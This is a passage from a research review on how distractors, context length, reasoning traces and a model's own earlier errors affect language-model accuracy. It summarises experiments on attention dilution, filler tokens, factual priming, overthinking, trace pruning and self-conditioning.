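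The most successful single change was a form of sparse attention. Partway through the network, the model keeps the 256 documents with the highest attention scores and ignores the rest. With this change, the model scored 18.8% on MS MARCO and 78.5% on HotpotQA, nearly matching the conventional retriever. Part of the gain may come from cutting the number of documents to 256, the same number as in each training collection.

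Sharpening attention in an already trained model is less promising. Gao and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.9, which enlarges the differences between attention scores, and accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They think the rest of the model had adapted to the normal temperature during training.

These fixes protect statements that already score well, whether or not they are true. If a misleading statement scores higher than the useful one, scalable softmax will widen the gap between them, and sparse attention may discard the useful one.

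### Does attention to distractors cause the errors?

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added. In one problem, you have a cat and a dog, and there is a 46% probability that they have certain weights. The model gave the distracting text much more attention when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

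This is a correlation, because the study did not change the model's attention to see whether its answers changed. Attention to the irrelevant numbers may have caused the errors, but a model that has already gone wrong may also return to those numbers because it is using them in its calculation. A confusing problem could also cause both more errors and more rereading. Attention to a distractor isn't always a bad sign, since a model may have to read it to dismiss it.

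An earlier experiment did change the attention. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave Llama-3.2-3B 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They picked out the 20 heads that attended most to the relevant document and adjusted their weights:

- With no change, the model answered 59% of questions correctly.
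- With more attention on the relevant document, it answered up to 91.6%, which is higher than the 84.7% it scored when it saw that document alone.
- With much less attention on it, the score fell to 32.0%, close to the 27.6% it scored without the document.

Changing a few randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that attention in certain heads controls which document the model uses. They don't prove that weak attention caused all the original errors, because raising the weights also gave the model information about which document was relevant. Zhu and colleagues then trained an adjustment that didn't need this information, and its best score was 67.1%. Most of the larger gain therefore depended on knowing in advance which document contained the answer.

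### Does length do harm on its own?

In their tests, Du and colleagues made the relevant text as easy as possible to find by putting all of it in one block at the start, followed by the filler and then the question. On a task that asked for the sum of three listed numbers, Llama-3.1-8B's score started at 96% and fell by 59 points within about 7,000 tokens, while its score for copying the block word for word fell by only 8 points.

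The losses were less consistent in the larger commercial models of the time. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics but only 1.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Claude 3.5 lost 6.0 points on the mathematics and 67.6 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. These differences suggest that blank spaces, besides making the context longer, interfere with particular models and question formats.

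The strongest evidence for an effect of length was the test mentioned earlier, in which accuracy fell even though the model could not attend to the filler. Liu repeated this test on MMLU with two other models, and accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens. But in the secret-code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points when 32,000 tokens of neutral text were hidden and none when the same text was visible. Hidden tokens still count towards each word's position, so they leave a long gap of a kind that did not occur in the model's training. Some or all of the loss may come from that gap.

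This weakens the argument that length itself hurts accuracy, but doesn't rule it out. Recalling a code is easier than reasoning, and Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens. At that length, the neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while blank spaces lowered it to 36.0%.

Gao and colleagues provide further evidence that length matters. They shortened two contexts of 131,000 tokens each. The first started with 80% hard distractors, and they removed only those. The second started with 80% random Wikipedia passages, and they removed only those, leaving about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors throughout. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both cases as the contexts shrank to 47,000 tokens. If only competition mattered, removing four-fifths of the hard distractors should have helped far more than removing unrelated text. Removing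 hard distractors helped more only below 47,000 tokens, when almost none were left. However, random passages may compete more strongly than repeated filler, which is the only filler for which they report margins.

Together, these experiments suggest that competition from extra statements causes most of the loss when a model has to find a fact, and that length adds to it in some tasks, probably including reasoning. Du and colleagues reduced both problems by having GPT-4o copy out the relevant text and then answer from a new, short prompt containing only that text and the question. This raised its score by up to 4% on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. The copied text is also self-generated context, but it helps because it replaces the long context instead of adding to it.

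### Are generated statements close competitors?

Most of these experiments used text that researchers had inserted or retrieved. We can only infer that a model's own statements dilute attention in the same way, but there are good reasons to suspect it. Generated statements tend to repeat the question's wording and stay on its topic, and in the experiments described earlier, models favoured generated passages partly because they resembled the question. The other statements on a list may therefore act more like hard distractors than like unrelated text.

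Lee and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the hard distractors for their reasoning tasks, based on the questions. The table shows the model's scores when it later answered those questions.

| Text added to the question | BBEH-Mini (logic) | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 84.4 | 87.7 |
| Random documents | 66.3 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
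| Distractors it had written | 35.2 | 69.8 | 83.2 |

The model's own text did far more harm than random documents on the logic questions, slightly more on the science questions, and slightly less on the mathematics questions. However, Lee and colleagues had prompted for text that looked helpful but was irrelevant, and they filtered out false claims about the answer. Statements that a model writes to help itself should be useful more often, but they may also contain such false claims.

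A short list of statements probably causes less dilution than a long one. In contexts of 4,000 tokens, Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% on Natural Questions when none of the distractors were hard, 89.5% when 10% were, and 82.5% when all were. Twenty generated statements take up about a third of that length. For a model as strong as Llama-3.1-8B, a few idle statements on the right topic may do little harm, and a statement that supports the wrong answer is probably a greater danger. Dilution could matter more in reasoning traces and conversation histories, which can grow much longer.

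## When does a model's own reasoning help it, and when does it mislead?

Some reasoning usually helps a model, even on questions that don't require it. Further reasoning often adds little, and it can do harm when the question is easy or the model never learned the answer.

### Recalling a single fact

Gekhman and colleagues tested reasoning on questions that mostly have no intermediate steps, such as who wrote a certain book. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with or without reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, and from EntityQuestions. They took 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions that ask for the author of a work, a person's spouse, an artist's record label or the maker of a product.

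They sampled 100 answers per question and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. The advantage from reasoning lasted up to 100 attempts and often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. If reasoning only made likely answers likelier, its advantage should have shrunk as $k$ grew, because a model without reasoning would eventually produce the same answers. Reasoning therefore brought out answers that the models hardly ever gave without it.

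Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain this. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions have only one step, and reasoning didn't help more on the questions labelled as complex, although there were too few of those to compare precisely.

### Why meaningless text can help

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer reasoning trace gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the trace contains. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode can't explain the whole gain.

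With its real traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. Filler alone therefore produced at least three-quarters of the improvement on a single attempt. But no amount of filler matched real reasoning on a measure that gives more weight to larger values of $k$. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell steadily as the filler grew to 16,000.

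In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside a model when filler (dots or a count) separates the question from the answer. They gave two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, problems such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on sums of this kind and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

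They then read off the number that the model's internal state most resembled at each filler position. When the problem was to add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got a problem wrong, the two numbers were still present but the sum was missing.

To check whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal state at the filler positions from one problem into another that needed a different fact. The answer that fitted the copied fact rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases, which shows that it was using the dots to hold intermediate results.

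Not every filler works. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested several kinds with Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication. Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits cut it almost to zero, apparently because the lists changed the kind of output the model produced. Brauer and colleagues also found no benefit from filler placed before the question. This may partly explain why the blank spaces that Du and colleagues inserted before their questions brought no such gain.

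### Why recalled facts help more

The content of a trace also matters. Gekhman and colleagues had a model extract the facts from each trace and delete any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, either the list of facts or a sentence saying that the context held no facts, repeated to the length of the list. The model answered considerably more questions correctly with the facts. It did better still with reasoning on and the list in place of the trace, and on EntityQuestions it matched its results with full traces, which were far longer.

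Recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to recall, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. In the example about the tenth king of Nepal, they removed the line that named him and kept the other kings. The model then named him correctly without reasoning. With filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

The filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer without connecting it to the question, and these could have acted as hints. A stricter filter that deleted every mention of the answer reduced the gain, but the facts still did much better than filler. These lists closely resemble the generated statements in earlier experiments, and all the statements are in the context at once, so such statements can still help a fairly recent model.

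Priming can work only if the model has the answer stored. Calderon and colleagues measured how often it does, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, the model might have to say where Oasis played its first concert and, in reverse, which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

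The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and still 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning helped most with facts that were hard to reach. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 percentage points for facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. When a model had not stored a fact, reasoning recovered it at most a fifth of the time.

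### When a recalled fact is false

A model can also invent facts in its trace. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 traces per question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to judge each fact separately. They set aside traces that contained no facts or that the checker could not settle. The table shows the percentage of remaining traces that ended in a right answer.

| Facts in the trace | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
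|---|---|---|
| All true | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| At least one false | 26.4 | 32.2 |

These gaps overstate the effect of false facts, because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not it writes false facts. It writes 100 traces for each question, and 20 of the easy question's traces and 80 of the hard one's contain a false fact. Across both questions, the traces with only true facts are right 74% of the time and the others 26%, a gap of 48 points, even though false facts have no effect on the answers.

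Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least 10 traces containing a false fact and at least 10 containing only true facts, and dropped those that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each question, they plotted the model's accuracy on traces with a false fact against its accuracy on traces with only true facts. If false facts made no difference and accuracy were measured exactly, the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

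This is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance variation also flattens a fitted line. Suppose that false facts have no effect, that the true success rates of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that each question has $n$ traces with only true facts. The expected slope of an ordinary fitted line is then

$$\frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/(6n)} = \frac{n}{n+2},$$

where 1/12 is the variance of the true rates and $1/(6n)$ is the average variance from sampling. The slope would be 0.83 with 10 traces per question and 0.96 with 50. Many questions probably had more than 10, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain a good part of it.

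A simulation in the same study gives a better estimate. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly picked trace would lead to a right answer, first picking from all the traces and then from narrower groups. The table gives the averages as percentages.

| Traces to pick from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
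| Those that recall only true facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Every question counts equally in each row, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. On SimpleQA-Verified, about two-thirds of the improvement came from choosing traces that recalled any facts, and the rest came from requiring those facts to be true. The method also needs many web searches because it checks every fact, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead.

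Even a gap within a single question doesn't prove that false facts cause wrong answers. The model may settle on the wrong person early in a trace, which could lead to both the false details and the wrong answer. A trace that lists more facts is also more likely to include a false one, and a model may write more when it has trouble answering. The checker also counted a fact as false if it found no evidence for it, so it may have mislabeled some obscure true facts. A direct test would be to change one fact in a trace and have the model answer again.

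Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found that wrong answers from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters contained twice as many words like "wait" and "however" as right answers. But when they stopped the model from writing these words, its accuracy hardly changed. So the words were mostly a sign that the model was having difficulty, not the cause of its mistakes.

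### Some reasoning or more reasoning?

The benefits described so far were mostly measured by comparing reasoning with no reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compares shorter with longer reasoning in 14 models on three sets of factual questions. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. o4-mini wrote over eight times as many tokens at its highest setting and scored about the same. Several models also gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens.

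Most of the models had instructions to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". When they reasoned for longer, they often gave wrong answers to questions they had previously declined. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers were to such questions, so the extra reasoning rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In one trace, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

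Zhao, Hooi and Ng see confirmation bias in such traces. They point out that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through a trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer typically appeared after more tokens than at low effort. Higher effort mainly increased how much the model wrote after the wrong answer appeared.

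They also prove a limit on what reasoning can achieve. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $M$ the trained model, $T$ all the text that the model writes and $R$ its final answer. For facts that can't be worked out from other facts,

$$I(A; R \mid c) \le I(A; T \mid c) \le I(A; M \mid c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In words, a model's text can't contain more information about such a fact than training left in the model. This explains why reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It doesn't explain failures to recall stored facts, which Calderon and colleagues found to be behind more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

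Whether more reasoning helps depends on whether the model can get new information. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on questions that require difficult searches from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

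Longer reasoning can also make models get very easy questions wrong. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning budget increased. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less.

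Gema and colleagues' most striking result is harder to interpret. When they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. This drop did not occur when they controlled the amount of reasoning, so the longest traces may simply have been attempts that were already going wrong. They also designed these tasks to expose problems, and longer reasoning did not lower accuracy in this way on standard arithmetic tests.

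A simple calculation shows how reasoning can help even though longer reasoning does harm. Suppose that a model can answer a share $b$ of questions without reasoning and could recall the answers to a further share $g$ if it wrote enough. Each block of text brings out 30% of the answers still to be recalled, and has a 2% chance of leading the model away from a right answer for good. After $n$ blocks, accuracy is roughly

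$$\big(b + g\,(1 - 0.7^n)\big) \times 0.98^n.$$

The table compares a set of questions that have many answers to recall ($b$ = 20%, $g$ = 40%) with a set the model can already answer ($b$ = 100%, $g$ = 0).

| Blocks of reasoning | Answers hard to recall | Answers already available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 39% | 96% |
| 5 | 48% | 90% |
| 10 | 48% | 82% |
| 20 | 40% | 67% |
| 40 | 27% | 45% |

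On the hard set, 40 blocks are better than none but much worse than five. On the easy set, reasoning can only do harm. The numbers are invented, and real models don't decline this fast on ordinary tasks, partly because they can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

### Shortening a trace

If the later parts of a trace add more risk than benefit, removing them might improve the answer. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems. They cut off each trace and told the model to answer immediately. The model kept over 90% of its right answers with the first three-quarters of the trace, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Some wrong answers also became right, more often with shorter traces.

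The loss is larger than it may sound, because the model was usually right. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, measured the same model at 87.0% on the same test. At that level, losing 10% of right answers would lower accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, and the model would have to correct two-thirds of its wrong answers to make up for it. Some of the corrections could also be due to chance, since a second attempt from the full trace would change some answers too.

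Training a model to stop early worked better than cutting off its reasoning. Han and colleagues included shortened reasoning traces when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and rewarded short answers only if they were correct. On a set of Olympiad problems, the model's output became 46.3% shorter and its accuracy rose by 4.6%.

Choi and colleagues removed text from the middle of the trace instead of the end. At intervals of 200 tokens, they did the following:

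1. They inserted a note telling the model that time was up and that it should summarise.
2. They measured how much attention the marker that ends the reasoning gave to each earlier token.
3. They deleted tokens from the model's working memory, starting with the reasoning steps that received the least attention.
4. They removed the note and let the model continue.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 57.9% to 63.4%. Nearly all of this gain came from three small competition tests, on which the model solved 58 problems out of 100 instead of 48. On the other three tests, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The choice of which tokens to delete may not have mattered much on one of the competitions, AIME 2025, where the model solved three extra problems with random deletion and four with deletion by attention. On AIME 2024, however, it solved no extra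 problems with random deletion and three with deletion by attention.

Choi and colleagues also stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off attempts that would have succeeded. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model without deleting anything and got 54.8% on AIME 2024 and 42.3% on AIME 2025, compared with the 46.7% and 36.7% that Choi and colleagues got with deletion. Pan and colleagues' correct answers averaged about 7,000 tokens, so they probably allowed traces longer than Choi and colleagues' limit. On hard problems, having enough tokens to finish may help more than deleting distractions.

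ChainPrune trains models to write shorter reasoning traces. Pan and colleagues sampled 16 traces for each training problem, merged steps that meant the same thing, and looked for short routes to the right answer. They then trained the model to prefer these routes to traces that were wrong or much longer. Across five tests, the models wrote 28.1% fewer tokens and 26.8% fewer steps without losing accuracy.

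Another model, with some human checking, judged that the new traces contained 57.8% fewer faulty steps. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 3.7 points on four of the tests. The model had therefore probably already been correcting or ignoring many of the faulty steps.

### Recovering from a wrong turn

A model's ability to correct itself depends on the kind of mistake. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted four kinds of text at the start of a trace and let the model continue:

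- rambling with no information in it
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a faulty solution to the right question

One study used versions of DeepSeek R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked directly, the larger models could nearly always tell that reasoning about an unrelated question was unhelpful. When the same text was inserted into their own reasoning, they often continued from it instead of returning to the original question. Every kind of inserted text lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of the model's original score.

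Larger models were not better at recovering from inserted text. When the text was a short opening about an unrelated question, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang, Lee and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 28 it had continued with the unrelated question. It checked its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30, but only for details within the line it was already following.

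Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when that text was a faulty solution or a complete solution to an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

These tests probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. A model asked about a polynomial is unlikely to start reasoning about photosynthesis, as one of the inserted passages did. The faulty solutions are more realistic, but a weaker model wrote them, and all of them ended in a wrong answer. A mistake in a model's own trace may not lead to a wrong answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues also could not insert text into the traces of the leading commercial models, which may recover better. Sinha and colleagues' results with planted errors suggest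 they do, although those errors were in the models' earlier answers, not in their reasoning.

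## Why do a model's own errors lead to more errors?

Many models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. The most likely cause is that the model imitates the pattern of errors in its context. Longer contexts also cause errors by themselves, and models tend not to correct their own earlier statements, but neither fully explains the effect. Models that reason before answering are less affected, though not on every task.

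### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task in which a model could fail only by making mistakes in simple steps. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model looked up its number, added it to the running total and replied with only the new total. The model needed no planning skill, because the user chose each word, and no outside knowledge, because the list contained all the numbers.

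Suppose that "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, and that the model slips in the second turn.

| Turn | Word | Right total | Model's answer | Total right? | Turn right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm (88) | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | coach (−31) | 57 | 67 | No | No |
| 3 | doubt (−64) | −7 | 3 | No | Yes |

In turn 3 the model correctly subtracts 64 from 67, and its total is wrong only because of the earlier error. If totals were scored, a model would normally stay wrong after one error, and nobody could tell whether it was getting worse at the individual steps. Turn accuracy therefore measures only whether the step from the previous answer to the new one is correct.

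This measure would penalise a model that noticed its error and went back to −7, but that probably made little difference here. Without written reasoning, even the largest models Sinha and colleagues tested could not reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once, so they could hardly have recalculated a total after 100 turns.

If a model got every turn right with the same probability $p$, its chance of finishing $H$ turns without a slip would be $p^H$. That chance falls to one half at

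$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is 69 turns for 99% accuracy and about 14 turns for 95%. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, was nearly perfect on its first turn, yet its chance of a clean run fell below one half within 15 turns. Turn accuracy itself was declining as the sum went on. The models could look up numbers almost perfectly when they did nothing else, and they could add two numbers almost perfectly. Accuracy slipped when they had to carry a total from turn to turn, even if the user gave them the numbers directly.

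### Planting errors in the record

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and compared turn accuracy at turn 100. They kept the length and format of the history the same each time.

Even when the record contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. The largest models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect over those 100 turns, but their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose.

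Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model's errors lead to more errors because much of its training consists of predicting the most likely next token. After a column of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a task from a few worked examples. Larger models are better at that, which would explain why they have this problem too.

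Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs to see whether self-conditioning happens outside an artificial task. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text) resembled it. These estimates are loose because an agent may repeat a failed search simply for lack of a better option, and might do the same if it couldn't see its earlier attempts.

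*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found a similar pattern in long factual answers. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, and the ratio of the two rates rose from 1.28 to 2.85 across Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Differences in topic difficulty could produce such a ratio even if no claim influenced the next. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, where the model knew at least part of the topic, the ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.71.

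Obscure details may still cluster within an answer, so even the lower figures don't prove that one false claim causes another. A model with a higher ratio can also make fewer errors. In a hypothetical example, a small model makes an unsupported claim 60% of the time after an unsupported one and 47% of the time after a supported one, a ratio of 1.28. A larger model with rates of 30% and 10.5% has a ratio of 2.86 but is more reliable in both situations.

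### Why did reasoning models resist?

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition in the running-sum task. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, reinforcement learning rewards these models for completing a task, which may weaken their tendency to continue whatever the context contains. Second, the software deletes a thinking model's reasoning after each turn, so the model works out each new turn with less of its past in its context.

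Testing them separately requires varying the training and the traces independently. Sinha and colleagues' experiments cover three of the four combinations.

| | Old reasoning kept | Old reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model prompted to reason | Accuracy fell as planted errors increased | Model stopped reasoning |
| Model trained to reason by reward | Not tried | Accuracy held steady |

The missing experiment would keep a thinking model's earlier reasoning traces in its context, with errors in them that match the wrong answers. If the model stayed accurate, training would be the better explanation for why earlier errors don't lead it to make more. If its accuracy fell, the better explanation would be that the old traces are normally removed. The errors have to match because a correct calculation followed by a wrong answer would test how the model handles a contradiction.

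Later work suggests that rewarding success is not enough by itself. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) trained small models by rewarding right answers, then tested them on questions with three wrong answers already in the conversation. On a test about people's motives that was not part of the training, Qwen3-4B scored 41.5% before training and 42.5% after it. When the training questions also included planted wrong answers, it scored 62.1%. The gain seems to come from practice at succeeding despite visible errors. A model that learns to reason at length gets such practice from its own false starts, but the comparison is indirect because these small models had no long reasoning phase.

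Reasoning models can also become less resistant to errors in the context when it contains more than bare answers. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave such models problems together with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from strong open models, on problems that those models solved only some of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

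| Model and test | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond (science) | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA Diamond | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5, HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HMMT 2025 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |

Qwen3's model family ignored wrong totals in the running sum, but here one wrong draft lowered Qwen3's score by 23 points. A draft contains reasoning that the model can reuse, as an old trace would, while a bare total contains almost none. This favours the explanation that the family ignored wrong totals because old traces were removed, although the tasks also differ in other ways. The leading commercial models' scores fell much less, but on only 21 mathematics problems.

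### Which parts of a task suffer?

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records, one per message. For each record, it wrote how many it had processed so far, copied a code in capitals and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's real answers, including its mistakes, stayed in its context.

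In 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong, and errors in copying and adding stayed below 0.5% per step. But the risk of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The experiment's design caused part of this rise, because a code could reappear after a 300-step gap only late in a run. The model also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in the first half and 39 times in the second.

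Self-conditioning can't explain all of this. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the risk still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Eight errors are weak evidence, but a run on a second machine gave a similar result.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each message. The counter failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no measurable harm. Total length is an unlikely cause, because the block made the context only 14% longer at step 100, and runs without the block later passed that length with no counter errors. The block separated the model's last count from the next one, so it may have interrupted a simple pattern.

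In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's counts to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, each later step was right, since it added one to the previous count. An error can therefore persist without making the model less accurate at each step, so a long series of wrong answers isn't necessarily a sign of self-conditioning. This doesn't contradict the result for the running sum, because adding one is far easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total, and the record contained only one planted error.

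A short reminder of the true count before each message corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs. With the irrelevant block, the counter failed within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, in 19 when Serval added neutral text as long as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error restored the count for at least five steps in only 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those later failed again. The experimenter supplied the true count each time, which an ordinary system might not be able to do.

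### Earlier evidence

Earlier work on snowballing hallucinations had already described how one error can lead to another. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can't work out in a single step, such as whether a number is prime, whether any senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 still began 96% of its answers with "yes" or "no", and ChatGPT 98%, before any reasoning. The explanations that followed supported the answer already given. GPT-4 was right only 17% of the time and ChatGPT 40%.

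ChatGPT later recognised 67% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own. These rates may overstate how well the models detect their errors, because every claim they judged was false, so a model biased towards answering "no" would have scored well.

Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers. They made no mistakes on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown the claim separately. Reasoning first prevented many initial errors but didn't make the model much better at recovering from the ones it still made.

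*Blinded by Generated Contexts* found that models favoured generated passages over Wikipedia passages even when another model had written them. Models usually favoured their own passages more strongly. The exception was the smaller Llama 2 model, which preferred the larger Llama 2 model's passages to its own.

The models' own knowledge did not explain their preference for generated passages. A good part of it came from the passages being complete, rather than from the models having written them. The researchers measured the preference on a scale from −1 (always Wikipedia) to 1 (always the generated passage). When they cut the generated passages off mid-thought, as the Wikipedia excerpts often were, GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and the larger Llama 2 model's fell from 0.61 to 0.22. The passages' length and similarity to the question stayed nearly constant.

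### Imitation, trust or length?

Sinha and colleagues held length constant while they varied the errors in the running-sum task, so length can't explain their main result. Length is still a separate problem, especially for small models.

If trust is the cause, the same error should do less harm under someone else's name. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the model's unfinished answer or in the user's message, and measured the gap as

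$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}.$$

Language models often fail to correct an error in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. This gap averaged 64.5% across 14 models without a reasoning phase. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a typical model explained the mistake, but when the same words were in its own answer, it stopped without correcting them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of the gap, so the models had the knowledge to correct themselves. Tsui points to their training examples as an explanation. Most of these contained no words of self-correction, whereas examples written by reasoning models often contained dozens.

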